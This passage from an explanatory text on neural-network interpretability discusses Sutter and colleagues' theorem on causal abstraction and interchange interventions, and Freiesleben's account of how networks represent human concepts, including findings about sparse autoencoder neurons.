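Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of correct outputs. Researchers usually find the map by training it to maximize this accuracy.

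Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak conditions, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that performs the task if the map can be any invertible function. The possible inputs must be countable, as strings of text are. At every layer, different inputs must produce different activation vectors, and every output must be reachable from some activation vector. The network's structure must also have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

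The result relies on each activation vector identifying its input. A sufficiently complex map can compute the algorithm's variable from the vector and place it in the chosen coordinates. After the swap, the inverse map can send the new combination to an activation vector that produces the required output. The algorithm then comes from the alignment map, so a perfect score is not evidence of how the network performs the task.

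The theorem assumes that the network can perform the task, but the experiments also included untrained networks. In randomly initialised versions of the small network, the most complex maps reached an accuracy above 80%. The researchers also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences such as "Ann and Bob went out, and Ann gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Bob". The algorithm's one variable recorded the order of the names. Nonlinear maps reached 100% on randomly initialised models of every size. Untrained models can't complete the sentences, and the two smallest models failed to learn the task even after training.

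One reply, from Sutter and colleagues, is that the theorem proves only that a map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. One algorithm for the equality task, which copies the first vector before doing anything else, stayed at about 50% accuracy even with nonlinear maps. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the maps' limited capacity, since the activations did seem to contain the vector. This reply is weaker for the language models, because the researchers measured accuracy there on held-out examples.

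A stronger reply is to restrict the kind of map allowed. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps came close to a perfect score only after full training, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's. An eight-layer nonlinear map was nearly perfect throughout, including before training. The linear test therefore distinguished a model that could do the task from one that could not. However, this test assumes that the network encodes the relevant variables linearly, which may be false for some of them.

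Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose between a simple map, which might miss a concept the network represents, and a complex one, which might seem to find a concept that isn't there. Researchers had the same dispute about probes. Controls for memorisation and measures of complexity helped but didn't resolve it. Running the same map on an untrained network is at least a useful check, because a perfect score there shows that the map is too powerful for the test to be informative.

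The theorem is a weaker objection to the simplest interventions. Setting a chosen neuron to zero uses no trained map that could supply an algorithm missing from the network. As with joining units by OR, a success is informative only if the method could have failed.

### Human concepts without neurons of their own

Freiesleben argues that networks may learn human concepts without storing them in single neurons. By his definition, part of a network represents a concept if it is active on the concept's instances and if removing or changing that part alters the concept's role in the network's predictions. The definition applies to parts of any size, so a whole layer could represent a concept even if no single neuron does.

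Freiesleben cites transfer learning, in which layers trained for one task also work well for another, as evidence that networks learn general concepts. Concept activation vectors suggest that some of these concepts are human ones. They show, for example, that an image classifier relies on colours such as red to recognise fire engines. But noise too faint for people to notice can make a classifier label a panda as a gibbon, so networks must also rely on features that people do not use. He concludes that networks probably learn a mixture of human and non-human concepts.

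Later results support his distinction between learning a concept and having a neuron for it. In Zhang and colleagues' spelling task on Gemma-2-2B, a linear probe could reliably identify a token's first letter, but few letters had an SAE neuron that even roughly matched. Sutter and colleagues found that linear combinations worked better than selected neurons, which also fits his view, although their network was very small.

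Some SAE neurons match human concepts very well, such as the one with an F1 of 0.98 for tench. This complicates the argument but does not contradict Freiesleben's claim about the original network. An SAE neuron typically takes a weighted sum of many of the network's activations as input, so a concept can be spread across the network and still have a single neuron in the SAE.

A good match also meets only half of his definition. The SAE is a separate network, so switching off one of its neurons changes nothing in the original network unless a researcher makes a corresponding change there. One way is to multiply the neuron's decoder vector by its activation, subtract the result from the original activation vector, and run the remaining layers. The tench neuron's F1 depends only on the encoder, so it does not measure whether this subtraction would make DINOv3 worse at distinguishing tench from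 other fish.
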